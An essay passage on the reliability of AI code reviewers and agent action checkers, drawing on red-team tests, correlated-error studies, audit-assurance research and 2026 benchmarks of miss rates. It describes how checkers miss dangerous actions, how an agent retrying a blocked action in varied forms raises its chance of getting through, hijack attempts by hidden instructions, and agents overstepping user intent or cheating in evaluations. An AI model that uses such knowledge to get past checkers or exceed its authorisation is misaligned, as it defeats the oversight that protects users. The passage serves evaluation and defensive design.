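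In August 2026 Anthropic published the results of a test it had commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against Claude models working under auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. The upper bound on the success rate is 3/720, or about 0.4 percent, if all 720 runs count as independent, and 3/72, or about 4 percent, if only the 72 scenarios do.

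The right bound depends on the claim. For the average success rate on these same 72 scenarios, 0.4 percent is reasonable. But a user is more likely to care about the next attack, which will be a new one, and rerunning an old scenario adds less evidence about that than running a new one. By a standard formula, *n* trials with correlation ρ count as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent trials. If the runs of each scenario had a correlation of 0.5, ten runs would count as 1.8 independent trials, and the whole test as about 131. The bound would then be 2.3 percent. Nobody can estimate the correlation from this test, because it produced no failures to compare.

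The result is also weak evidence about the checker. When Trajectory Labs ran the latest Claude models without auto mode, the attacks succeeded 0.09 percent of the time on average. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce fewer than one success on average, so a score of zero was quite likely even if the checker did nothing. Codex's Auto-review had more to catch on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03 percent of attacks succeeded without a reviewer and 5.83 percent succeeded with it. That suggests the reviewer let through about three in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, although OpenAI has since released a newer version.

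### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

To claim that an action checker wrongly approves fewer than one action in a million, a vendor would need about three million independent, realistic trials without a failure, and someone would have to check that every approval was correct. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) analyzed this problem for software in aircraft and industrial plants in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. The usual requirement for critical aircraft systems was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

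They asked what someone with no prior view of a program's failure rate should believe after it has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. By their calculation, the chance that it will survive a further time *t* is:

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without one is only one half. For an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, testers would first have to watch it run for a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without one.

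Someone who already has good reason to trust the program needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from that prior trust. In one example, the target is an even chance that the program runs for a million hours without failure, but the testers can test for only a thousand hours. To conclude that the program meets the target, they would have to more or less believe it did before they started testing.

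Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem, because faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early and the rare ones remain. In data from a command and control system, the average time between failures was 289 units after 6,380 units of testing. After nearly twelve times as much testing, the average was less than four times as long. An AI reviewer that a vendor improves after each reported miss will probably show similar diminishing returns.

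Computers have become much faster since then, and in their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheaper computing had made far longer tests possible. They also said they had never set a fixed numerical limit, since what testers can establish depends on the system and the available evidence. But once tests are long enough, the main doubt is whether the test set-up and its answer key are right. This is a real concern for AI reviewers, because a vendor can run millions of cases, but an answer key that is wrong once in a thousand cases can't support a claim of one failure in a million.

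### Two clean verdicts

An owner who doubts one reviewer may add another, but the second helps less if it tends to miss the same problems. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 percent of problems. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.20 × 0.20, or 4 percent. But if the second reviewer misses 60 percent of what the first missed, both will miss 0.20 × 0.60, or 12 percent. At a base rate of 10 percent and with no false alarms, one clean verdict leaves a 2.2 percent chance of a problem. Two clean verdicts leave a 0.4 percent chance if the misses are independent, but 1.3 percent if the misses overlap this much.

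Reviewers with nothing in common can still miss the same problems, because some problems are harder to spot. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about separately written versions of the same program, which fail together on difficult inputs even if the programmers never met. Suppose that 80 of 100 problems are easy and each reviewer misses 5 percent of them, while 20 are hard and each reviewer misses 80 percent of those. Each reviewer then misses 4 easy problems and 16 hard ones on average, or 20 percent overall. Even if two reviewers work entirely separately, they will miss about 13 of the same problems, nearly all of them hard.

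The 60 percent overlap corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between the two reviewers' misses, and there is evidence of similar correlations among leading models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked AI judges which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the formula for correlated trials, the three judges provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. Question difficulty, as measured by weaker models, didn't explain the overlap.

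Using reviewers from different companies may not help much. In the same experiment, the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models, all from Google. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones shared more of their errors, even across companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance.

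Adding reviewers does not remove this limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. An owner who feels almost certain after nine clean verdicts could therefore still be wrong, because all nine reviewers can err on the same item.

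The evidence on code review is more mixed than the evidence on judging answers. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written work, including code and tutorials. Two reviews by the model that had written the work found 42.7 percent of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by another company's model raised this to 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

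*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) found less benefit. Adding a second model to Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 caught few new bugs and added the second model's false alarms. In 19 of 150 code samples, none of the five models found anything. A second reviewer still seems worth having for login code if it's cheap, but the owner shouldn't multiply the two miss rates unless someone has measured how often the second reviewer catches what the first one missed.

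### What breaks these sums

The base rate is often the least certain number. If the owner knows only that between 1 and 30 percent of changes like this one contain a problem, a clean result from a reviewer with a 17 percent miss rate leaves a risk of 0.2 to 6.8 percent. He also needs the rate for changes like this one, since a company-wide average would mix login code with spelling corrections. A company can do without a base rate by having people re-examine a sample of the items its reviewer has cleared.

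Even a measured base rate depends on what counts as a problem. Shen and colleagues found that for 32 of the 55 patches they counted as wrong, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stronger test checked. If those patches were acceptable, both the base rate and the reviewers' miss rates would change.

Miss rates depend just as much on the test cases. The checker that missed 17 percent of real dangerous actions missed only 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. At a base rate of 10 percent, using the lower figure would cut the apparent risk after a clean verdict from 1.9 to 0.6 percent, even though the checker hadn't changed. Artificial cases can also be harder than real ones, and Anthropic warns against treating a later miss rate of 7 percent on hostile examples as the rate in ordinary use. Littlewood and Strigini insisted in 1993 that test cases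 be statistically representative of real use, and knew of no way to convert a reliability measurement from one environment into one for another.

The calculations also assume that the developer doesn't change the code in response to the reviewer. Suppose the developer runs Copilot privately, fixes everything it flags and submits the code, and the owner then runs Copilot again. If both runs make the same judgements, the second clean verdict adds nothing, because any remaining faults are ones that Copilot misses. With the 17 percent miss rate and a base rate of 10 percent, an owner who multiplied the two miss rates would estimate the risk at 0.3 percent when it is still 1.9 percent. Repeated AI reviews vary somewhat, so the second run may catch a little more, but the owner's evidence has still lost most of its value, even though the developer has done nothing dishonest.

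An AI agent can adapt much faster. When Claude Code's checker blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason and lets it try another way. After three blocks in a row, it brings in the user. If an agent kept trying the same dangerous action in different forms, and the checker had an independent 17 percent chance of missing each one, the agent would have a 43 percent chance of getting through within three attempts. The checker will usually judge similar attempts similarly, which lowers the figure, but an agent that learned from each refusal could raise it. The Trajectory Labs test doesn't show how much this learning would help, because the firm had tuned its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models it reported on.

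## How readers understand audit reports: surveys and wording experiments

A project owner who reads "no issues found" is likely to judge it by what he thinks a review does and how reassuring the words sound, rather than work out a false omission rate. Readers of audit reports do much the same, and accounting researchers have studied them since the 1970s. These researchers use the term *expectation gap* for the difference between what people expect of auditors and what they think auditors deliver.

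### One gap with three causes

Liggio used the term "expectation gap" in 1974 for the difference between how people expected auditors to perform and how they did perform. In 1978 the Cohen Commission, an inquiry into auditors' responsibilities in the United States, compared what the public expected or needed with what auditors could reasonably accomplish. Porter argued in 1993 that these definitions were too narrow because they ignored auditors who did less than they reasonably could. She defined the gap as the difference between what society expects of auditors and how it perceives their performance.

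Porter then divided the gap by cause, and *Whether the audit expectation-performance gap is expanding amid changes in audit landscape?*, a Sri Lankan survey by Kumari and Ajward (2023), gives examples of each. *Unreasonable expectations* are demands that no auditor could sensibly meet, such as guaranteeing that the accounts are correct. *Deficient standards* are rules that omit duties people may reasonably expect of auditors, such as reporting on a company's internal controls. *Deficient performance* covers existing duties that auditors seem to carry out badly, such as identifying illegal acts by company officers that directly affect the accounts.

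In New Zealand, Porter asked people inside and outside the financial world about 30 suggested duties. Quick (2020), in *The audit expectation gap*, a review of almost fifty years of research, gives her results and those of a Libyan survey by Masoud that used the same division:

| Survey | Unreasonable expectations | Deficient standards | Deficient performance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New Zealand (Porter, 1993) | 34% | 50% | 16% |
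| Libya (Masoud, 2017) | 36% | 49% | 15% |
| Sri Lanka (Kumari and Ajward, 2023) | 19% | 56% | 25% |

These percentages are less reliable than they look. Kumari and Ajward gave 1,025 people a list of 49 duties and asked whether auditors have each duty, how well they perform it and whether they should have it. To decide whether a new duty would be reasonable, they looked for agreement between company officers, who know what audits cost, and financially informed users, who benefit from them. For each duty in the gap, they calculated the percentage of people outside the profession whose expectations went unmet, then added the results across duties. The totals were 898 for deficient standards, 413 for deficient performance and 306 for unreasonable expectations.

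But these totals depend on how many duties were in each part of the gap. Fifteen counted towards deficient standards, ten towards deficient performance and eight towards unreasonable expectations. If each part had contained the same number of duties, and its average dissatisfaction had stayed the same, the shares would have been about 43, 30 and 27 percent. Adding more unreasonable duties to the list would probably have raised the share attributed to unreasonable expectations.

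The performance share also depends on people's beliefs about audits they have mostly never watched. Kumari and Ajward even counted people who couldn't judge how well auditors performed a duty together with those who thought auditors performed it poorly.

Still, in all three surveys, unreasonable expectations accounted for less than half of the gap. If that is roughly right, explaining audits better won't resolve most of the complaints. The accountancy body ACCA similarly argues that the public's lack of knowledge doesn't invalidate calls for auditors to do more or better. It also thinks the gap has persisted partly because expectations can grow along with what auditors can accomplish. If so, people will probably keep expecting more of AI reviewers that improve every few months.

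### What surveys leave open

In 1994 Epstein and Geiger asked American investors how much assurance they wanted that financial statements were free of material misstatements. Quick reports that 47 percent wanted absolute assurance against errors and 71 percent wanted it against fraud. An audit offers only reasonable assurance against either, and auditors are more likely to miss a misstatement due to fraud than one due to error.

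The 71 percent of investors who wanted absolute assurance that there was no fraud did not necessarily believe that a clean opinion provided it, since an investor can want that assurance and know she won't get it. Asking for it in a survey was also free, and investors might settle for less if they had to pay for the extra work.

Attitude surveys have other weaknesses. Quick warns that participants can easily tell what the researchers are looking for, which may bias their answers. A general opinion about auditors' duties also doesn't show what someone concludes from a particular report or does next. Schneider (2020), in *Does level of CPA firm assurance affect investing decisions?*, gave groups of participants information with one of four levels of assurance. His findings on how they assessed risk suggested that companies might pay for more assurance, but his findings on how much they invested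 suggested that this was unnecessary.

Questions with a right answer are more informative. Bedard and colleagues asked American investors in 2012 which information auditors had actually checked. Professional investors did better than amateurs, but many in both groups wrongly thought that information outside the financial statements was audited. An owner who assumes that Copilot read package.json makes the same kind of mistake. In a 2017 Dutch study by Boterenbrood, people who prepare accounts assumed that auditors worked to a lower materiality threshold than auditors actually used. Similarly, a developer may think that Codex reports every bug it finds, when on GitHub it flags only the two most serious grades.

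### Whether readers can tell the levels apart

The required wording differs between reasonable and limited assurance, but readers may not notice. Low and Boo (2012), in *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, tested this by giving different participants different versions of an assurance report. Each version gave either limited or reasonable assurance, and either included or left out *contrasting statements*. These statements compare the amount of evidence the practitioner collected and the level of assurance provided with those of the other kind of engagement. Low and Boo also measured participants' knowledge of assurance.

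Without contrasting statements, readers could not distinguish reasonable from limited assurance, so the phrases "in our opinion" and "nothing has come to our attention" were evidently not enough. Low and Boo then compared a limited assurance report that had the statements with a reasonable assurance report that lacked them, the combination the rules required at the time. Only the more informed readers could tell these apart. When both reports had the statements, less informed readers could too, and all readers distinguished the levels more strongly.

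The stronger report needs a note about the weaker one because someone who receives only a reasonable assurance report can't tell from it that a lower level exists, or that hers is the better of the two. If a company offers both a quick and a thorough AI review, the result of each should therefore mention the other. A warning on the quick review alone may reach only the people who already know the difference.

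Later experiments disagree about whether readers notice the level of assurance. In an experiment by Sheldon and Jenkins (2020), 153 Americans with some investing experience read a fictitious drinks company's report on its greenhouse gas emissions. Some also read an accountant's report giving limited or reasonable assurance. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average believability of the company's report was 1.77 with limited assurance, 1.80 with reasonable assurance and 1.77 with none.

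One reason may be that people took verification for granted. Sheldon and Jenkins asked the group that had seen no assurance report how thoroughly the emissions figures had been verified. Of 67 people, 62 thought there had been some verification, and 52 thought it had been at least moderate. The question may have planted the idea, although "no verification" was an available answer. Even so, the result is worrying for anyone who relies on silence from an AI reviewer, since readers may assume a review took place when none did.

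When the company's emissions were better than the industry average, believability rose from 1.44 without assurance to 2.08 with limited assurance, but only to 1.65 with reasonable assurance, which was not significantly different from none. Sheldon and Jenkins suggest that the limited assurance report helped because it mentioned a higher level, whereas the reasonable assurance report made no such comparison. This explanation fits Low and Boo's results, but it is a guess about a pattern in small groups, and the difference between limited and reasonable assurance wasn't significant.

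The result also depends on what readers are asked. When the company's emissions were worse than average, assurance had no measurable effect on how believable readers found its report. Yet the same readers were less put off investing in the company if an accountant had checked the figures. A team testing the wording of AI verdicts would therefore do well to record both what readers decide and how credible they find the verdict.

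Sheldon and Jenkins also describe earlier experiments, which had mixed results. Hasan and colleagues (2003) found that shareholders distinguished high assurance from three of four versions of a moderate assurance report. Hodge and colleagues (2009) found that the level of assurance had no overall effect on readers' confidence. Rivière-Giordano and colleagues (2018) found that financial analysts were less likely to recommend companies with a low level of assurance than companies with none, perhaps because the analysts wondered why a company had paid for only the cheaper check.

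Some reports give reasonable assurance on some figures and limited assurance on others. Sheldon (2016) tested such hybrids in *User Perceptions of CSR Disclosure Credibility with Reasonable, Limited and Hybrid Assurances*, the dissertation behind the 2020 article. Readers generally found the company's report about as credible and reliable with hybrid assurance as with either level alone. This doesn't show that they kept track of which figures had received the lighter check. The level of assurance made no significant difference to the credibility of the figures, so readers may have formed one impression of the whole report.

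An AI reviewer can easily produce something like a hybrid report by studying the main change closely, skimming the other files and posting a single verdict. Sheldon's results give little reason to expect that readers will trust the verdict less for the skimmed files unless it names them.

### Recognising the weaker report but trusting it too much

Readers can notice that one report offers less assurance and still give it too much credit. Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025), in *Managing Expectations*, compared 117 MBA students, standing in for ordinary investors, with 110 experienced auditors. Everyone read a fictitious electronics company's disclosure about its water use, along with an auditor's report giving limited or reasonable assurance. They then rated how confident they were that the disclosure was fairly stated, accurate and complete. The averages, on a scale from 1 to 11, were:

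| | Investors | Auditors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reasonable assurance | 7.38 | 7.52 |
| Limited assurance | 6.49 | 5.80 |

The investors did distinguish the levels, but their confidence fell by only 0.89 points between reasonable and limited assurance, compared with 1.72 for the auditors. The two groups' confidence didn't differ significantly with reasonable assurance, but the investors were more confident than the auditors with limited assurance.

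Inattention can't easily explain this. The limited assurance report stated that the work was substantially less in scope and gave no opinion, and participants had to answer questions about the report correctly before they could go on. The investors still adjusted too little by the auditors' standard.

Averaging the published figures for each question shows that, with limited assurance, investors scored nearly a point above auditors on whether the disclosure was fairly stated and on whether it was accurate, but only about 0.2 points above them on whether it was complete. Investors seem to have overrated the checking of what was disclosed more than the search for what was missing. Bhaskar and colleagues did not test this difference, so this interpretation is tentative.

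The overall gap of 0.69 points is modest, about a third of the typical spread among individual answers. It is also measured against the auditors' answers, which Bhaskar and colleagues accept reflect what auditors believe rather than what is correct. Researchers studying an AI reviewer could avoid this problem by asking developers how many of 100 cleared changes contain a fault and comparing their answers with the reviewer's measured false omission rate.

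### Longer reports and better-informed readers

One possible remedy is to explain more in the report, which Hatherly, Innes and Brown tried with British MBA students in 1991. The longer audit report changed how readers saw the audit, but it also raised their expectations about matters the report didn't mention. This is a *halo effect*, in which readers who form a good impression of some of the auditor's work may assume that the rest was done just as carefully.

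Later studies, which Quick summarises, found mixed results. In Australia, Monroe and Woodliff found in 1994 that new wording removed some differences between auditors and users but created others. Innes, Brown and Hatherly reported in 1997 that a longer report narrowed the gap overall but moved readers away from the auditors' view on some points. In Hong Kong, Leung and Chau found in 2001 that a longer report helped on the subjects it covered but could widen the gap in the long run.

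So explanations seem to correct readers' beliefs about the points they address, but the risk is in what readers infer about everything else. If Copilot posted a thoughtful paragraph about password handling, an owner might reasonably think better of its review of the whole pull request, including the library it never looked at. A longer verdict therefore needs to state what the reviewer didn't check, ideally next to what it did.

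Auditors have also begun to describe *key audit matters*, the issues they judged most significant in an audit. Quick warns that readers may mistake these for qualifications of a clean opinion. Similarly, a developer may mistake an AI reviewer's note about a difficult part of the code for a report of a defect.

More information can also improve a reader's impression without improving her understanding. In an experiment with bank directors, *Bank Directors' Perceptions of Expanded Auditor's Reports* found that disclosing the level of assurance significantly improved their perceptions of the accounts and the audit. This effect would be harmful if the directors already trusted the audit too much, though a vendor might still welcome it.

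Education has a somewhat better record. Pierce and Kilcommins found in 1996 that Irish students who had taken a module or course in auditing misunderstood auditors' duties, liability and reports significantly less. But Gramling and colleagues reported the same year that American students who took an auditing course still differed from professional auditors on several points. In Bangladesh, Siddiqui and colleagues found in 2009 that audit education reduced the gap, but that lessons on accounting scandals created some unreasonable expectations.

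Knowing what auditors' duties are doesn't make people satisfied with their work, either. In the Sri Lankan survey, auditing academics and accounting students largely agreed with auditors about auditors' duties, but every group outside the profession disagreed with auditors about how well auditors perform them. Porter's division would predict this, since teaching people what auditors do can correct a misunderstanding but can't improve an audit.

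### Three complaints about an AI reviewer

Suppose the owner merges the login change after Copilot's clean verdict. A week later an attacker gets into users' accounts, and the owner is angry with Copilot. What should change depends on where the fault was and what he had expected of the review.

If the fault was in the forty lines that Copilot read, he has a complaint about performance. One miss doesn't prove the complaint, because a reviewer with a 17 percent miss rate will miss some problems even when it is working as well as it can. He would need to know how often the reviewer should catch faults of this kind. Auditors have professional standards to measure their work against, but GitHub's warning that Copilot may miss problems doesn't set a minimum standard for its performance.

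If the fault came in with the outside library, or with the edit that the developer made after the review, Copilot did what GitHub says it does, and the complaint is that its remit was too narrow. The test that Kumari and Ajward used for auditors also applies here: would both the people who bear the burden of a wider review and the people who rely on it want one? For the late edit, they probably would, since Copilot's reviews are quick. A vendor could review every new edit by default, or a project could require it. Telling the owner more clearly that the edit went unreviewed would help him, but he would still have to get it checked.

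Perhaps the owner skipped the usual human review because he thought a clean verdict meant that the code had no faults. That expectation is unreasonable, and the right response is better wording or training, but it also matters where he got the idea. A score that means "Production ready" invites more trust than a statement that a review found nothing, and a vendor that chose those words can hardly blame the customer for believing them. For AI reviewers, Porter's division should separate the expectations users already had from those the supplier encouraged, which it currently doesn't.

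A company could run a version of Porter's survey on its own engineers. It might list twenty things an AI reviewer could do, such as reading dependency files, checking for missing tests or reporting every suspected bug, and ask which the reviewer does and which it should do. The vendor's documentation would supply the right answers to the first question. To judge how well the reviewer performs, the company could use measured miss rates, whereas Porter had to rely on opinions.

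### How far this carries over to engineers

Engineers should have some advantages over investors. They can read the code, run it and ask for another review, whereas a small investor can't inspect a company's water meters. They also see far more verdicts than an investor sees assurance reports. Quick doubts that anyone could educate millions of users of company accounts, but a software company can train a few hundred engineers in an afternoon.

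But an excellent programmer may not know what the reviewer leaves out, for example that Copilot skips package.json, and the readers who did best in Low and Boo's experiment were those who knew about assurance. Engineers may also read a verdict less carefully than the participants in these studies read their reports. Bhaskar and colleagues made participants answer questions about the report correctly, and Sheldon and Jenkins excluded people who failed comprehension checks, while an engineer with six pull requests waiting may see only a green tick.

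The sizes of these effects therefore shouldn't carry over. We can't use the 0.69-point gap for limited assurance to predict how far engineers will overrate "no issues found". The more general findings seem safer to apply, namely that readers need a comparison to understand a level of assurance and that many of them overestimate how much was checked.

Engineers may not learn a reviewer's limits from experience. In a 2009 study of Iranian bank loan officers, Noghondari and Foong found that accounting knowledge reduced the expectation gap but accounting experience did not, and that officers with a wider gap made worse loan decisions. Experience may help even less in code review. If only one change in ten contains a problem, a reviewer that approves everything will be right nine times in ten, so engineers who merge those changes will remember it as reliable even though it checked nothing.

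## How often AI reviewers miss problems: tests with known answers

Engineers learn little about a reviewer's misses from daily use, so testers have to measure them on items with known faults. They give the reviewer these items without the answers and count the faults it fails to report. The hard part is finding known faults that resemble those the reviewer will meet in use, because the test can't include faults that nobody knows about.

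### Where the known answers come from

A tester who plants faults in sound work, as Song did with 150 errors, knows exactly what the reviewer should find. But planted faults include only mistakes the tester thought of, and they may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, planted faults in scientific data, then tested an AI auditor and an ordinary program that compared the data with its documentation. Of 140 faulty items, the program flagged 92 and the AI flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, so each caught some that the other missed.

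Test items presumed to be sound need checking too. When Dong read the AI auditor's flags on these items, some pointed to real defects accidentally introduced while the test was being built. A tester who skipped this step would have counted those flags as false alarms.

Past bugs are more realistic, but turning them into a test takes several steps. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* builds half of its benchmark, CRBugBench, from pull requests that fixed bugs. It traces the lines that each fix changed or deleted back to the earlier pull request that last touched them, which probably introduced the bug. The reviewer receives the project as it stood at that time, with all later history removed, and isn't told that there is a bug. Three AI judges then decide by majority whether its review describes the bug. The other half consists of bugs that human reviewers pointed out before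 the merge.

This method leaves out every bug that nobody has found yet. Tracing bugs from their fixes also tends to miss bugs caused by missing code. If the login code never locked an account after repeated wrong passwords, the fix might only add lines, leaving no changed line to trace back. The labels are also imperfect. The designers checked 40 of the bugs by hand and accepted 37 as real defects that a reviewer could have detected.

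OpenAI tested its own code reviewer on issues from a narrower source. Trębacz and colleagues used comments that an earlier AI reviewer had made and people had confirmed, and they note that the set contains only issues people had already identified. The set also favours bugs that an AI reviewer can detect. If the old and new reviewers miss the same kinds of bug, those bugs are absent from the test and don't lower the new reviewer's score.

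Testing an action checker requires dangerous actions, which are rare. Anthropic collected its 52 real ones from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Because the set includes only actions that Claude attempted in real work and somebody noticed, it omits dangers that people overlook. Trębacz and colleagues found too few dangerous actions in OpenAI's own traffic, so they tested the company's checker mainly on synthetic ones.

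AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had the same difficulty with a monitor that looks for AI models cheating in its evaluations. It estimated the monitor's miss rate from examples of cheating that people had found by hand. Because the monitor may miss some cheating, AISI presents its counts as lower bounds, a sensible way to report any search that can miss cases.

### What the code-review benchmarks of 2026 found

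Some benchmarks count a problem as known if a human reviewer commented on it. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) gave eight leading models 350 pull requests, and they raised only 15 to 31 percent of the issues that human reviewers had raised. The models saw only the changed lines in that test, but all eight did worse when Kumar gave them more of the surrounding code.

A low score on human comments is fairly weak evidence of missed bugs, because people comment on many other things. CRBugBench sampled 8,639 threads of human review comments, and only 865 bugs passed its filters. The discarded threads included remarks on style, naming and missing tests, and concerns that the developer had answered.

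The other tests in this table use bugs or failed tests instead:

| Test | What counts as a known problem | Highest share caught |
|---|---|---:|
| Kumar | An issue that a human reviewer raised | 31% |
| Pereira and colleagues | A bug that someone later reported and fixed | about 34% |
| CRBugBench, before merging | A bug that a human reviewer pointed out | 79.6% |
| CRBugBench, after merging | A bug that someone found later | 64.2% |
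| Shen and colleagues | A patch that passes the usual tests but fails stronger ones | 55% |
| Dong | A short program that passes its visible tests but fails hidden ones | 30% with eight readings |

CRBugBench's 64.2 percent is more relevant to the project's owner than its 79.6 percent, because the bugs behind the lower figure had got past whatever review the project had at the time. They are the kind he hopes a second reader will catch. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model in the test, caught 64.2 percent of them, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 23 percent.

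Pereira and colleagues also used bugs that came to light later, yet their best result is only about half as high. They tested older models such as GPT-5.2, which mostly worked from the changed lines, whereas the CRBugBench reviewers could search the whole project and run code. The bugs also came from different projects, so the two results don't show how much each difference matters. The choice of model explains some of the gap, since within CRBugBench the average catch rate rose from 47.7 percent with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9 percent with Opus 5, released about five months later. A miss rate can therefore be out of date within months, though a newer model doesn't improve equally on every kind of change.

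In CRBugBench, the odds of catching a bug were about 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when the reviewer needed other files, knowledge of the project or a test run. The odds were about 1.9 times as high for severe bugs as for minor ones. All bugs were harder to find in larger changes. Reviewers also did worse on pull requests that were themselves bug fixes, perhaps because they concentrated on whether the fix worked and overlooked what else it broke.

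The reviewers found up to 25.5 percent fewer bugs in two large private codebases than in open-source projects. In the private code, 22.8 percent of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1 percent in the open-source projects. This difference explains about a fifth of the drop. A company that relies on a public benchmark is therefore likely to overestimate how well a reviewer will do on its own code.

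The leading models usually opened the file that contained the bug but often missed the bug itself. They looked at the file in 95.6 percent of runs, commented on it in 80.2 percent, and identified the bug in 56.2 percent. In one case from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the pull request's description both stated what the condition was meant to do. If Copilot's verdict came with a list of the files it had read, the owner would know what it had covered, but those files could still contain bugs it had missed.

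The miss rate also depends on the model's effort setting, which controls how much work it does before it answers. Shen and colleagues ran each Claude model at low, medium and high effort. Opus 5.5 accepted 67 percent of the wrong patches at low effort and 45 percent at high effort. Both settings produce the same one-word approval, so the owner can't tell which miss rate applies unless the verdict states the setting.

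In OpenAI's test, the reviewer consistently found fewer of the known bugs in code written by Codex than in code written by people, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less reasoning time. The same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, so one possible explanation is that it misses the same kinds of bugs in both roles. Another is that Codex had already avoided or fixed the easy bugs, leaving harder ones. Trębacz and colleagues suggest only that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to check. By a cruder measure, the reviewer did almost as well on Codex's code. Authors changed their code after 46 percent of its comments on Codex's work, compared with 53 percent for human work. But that measure covers only the comments the reviewer made, so it leaves out the bugs it missed.

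### How avoiding false alarms weakens a clean verdict

With the figures used earlier, a reviewer that follows OpenAI's formula for the value of a comment leaves out any possible bug that it estimates has less than about a 38 percent chance of being real. Suppose that in a month it finds 40 possible bugs, each in a different pull request, and gives each a 30 percent chance of being real. If those estimates are accurate, about 12 are real. The reviewer reports none of the 40, so if it has nothing else to report, all 40 pull requests get a clean verdict. This spares the developers about 28 false alarms but leaves the owner with about 12 unreported bugs.

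The formula would give a different result if the saving from a correct finding included the damage from a break-in. If that raised the saving from 100 minutes to 1,000, the threshold would fall to about 5 percent and the reviewer would report all 40 suspicions. The problem is that the formula counts only the time a comment saves the developer, while other people bear most of the harm from a miss.

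OpenAI lets customers instruct its reviewer to report only the most certain and critical issues, or as many findings as possible. In CRBugBench, a prompt that asked Claude Opus 4.8 to be comprehensive raised its catch rate from 46.6 to 52.6 percent for bugs found after merging, and raised the number of findings per review from about three to five. So a model's published miss rate applies only to the instructions used in the test.

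Anthropic measured its action checker before and after a step designed to remove false alarms, so its results show the trade-off more precisely. In the first stage, the model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions and answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage has the model reason about the same material before deciding.

In Anthropic's March 2026 results, the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4 percent, but raised the miss rate on 52 real dangerous actions from 6.6 to 17 percent. The second stage reviews only actions the first has blocked, so it can overturn a correct block but can't catch anything the first stage let through. Some increase in misses was therefore built into the design.

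Seventeen percent of 52 is nine actions, for which the exact 95 percent interval is roughly 8 to 30 percent, slightly wider than the range used earlier. The 6.6 percent figure doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs. On a much larger sample of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the second stage also roughly tripled the miss rate, from 1.8 to 5.7 percent.

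Anthropic had a good case for the second stage. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, 10,000 actions include ten dangerous ones. The full checker lets through about one more of those than the first stage alone, but it wrongly blocks 810 fewer safe actions. Without the second stage, those extra interruptions may lead people to turn the checker off. But anyone who reads an approval should know that the full checker misses more dangerous actions than the first stage alone. If 10 percent of actions were dangerous, an action cleared by the first stage alone would have about a 0.8 percent chance of being dangerous, compared with 1.9 percent for one cleared by the full checker.

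In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history, but the checker might treat the request as permission. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. An approval therefore doesn't mean that the action looked harmless, since the checker may have classed it as dangerous but authorised.

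OpenAI's action checker caught 90.3 percent of synthetic overeager actions (a miss rate of 9.7 percent), in which an agent goes beyond what the user wanted, such as by weakening a security setting or permanently deleting something. This doesn't show that OpenAI's checker is better than Anthropic's. Anthropic's checker missed three times as many real cases as synthetic ones, and OpenAI doesn't report the number of cases needed to calculate an interval. For synthetic attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions, OpenAI reports a catch rate of 99.3 percent. That rate falls to 90.2 percent when harmful deletions and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues considered most of those misses not serious enough to block. Independent stress tests of action checkers have found higher miss rates than the vendors' own tests.

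The factor by which a clean verdict divides the odds of a problem combines both kinds of error in a single number. The results so far give:

| Reviewer | False alarms | Misses | Clean verdict divides the odds by |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's action checker, first stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 13.9 |
| Anthropic's action checker, both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.9 |
| OpenAI's action checker, synthetic cases | 0.9% | 9.7% | 10.2 |
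| Claude code reviewers in Shen and colleagues, all settings | 8.6% | 58.6% | 1.6 |
| Dong's AI auditor, eight readings | 16.0% | 70.0% | 1.2 |
| Dong's AI auditors, twenty readings by three model families | 36.0% | 51.8% | 1.2 |

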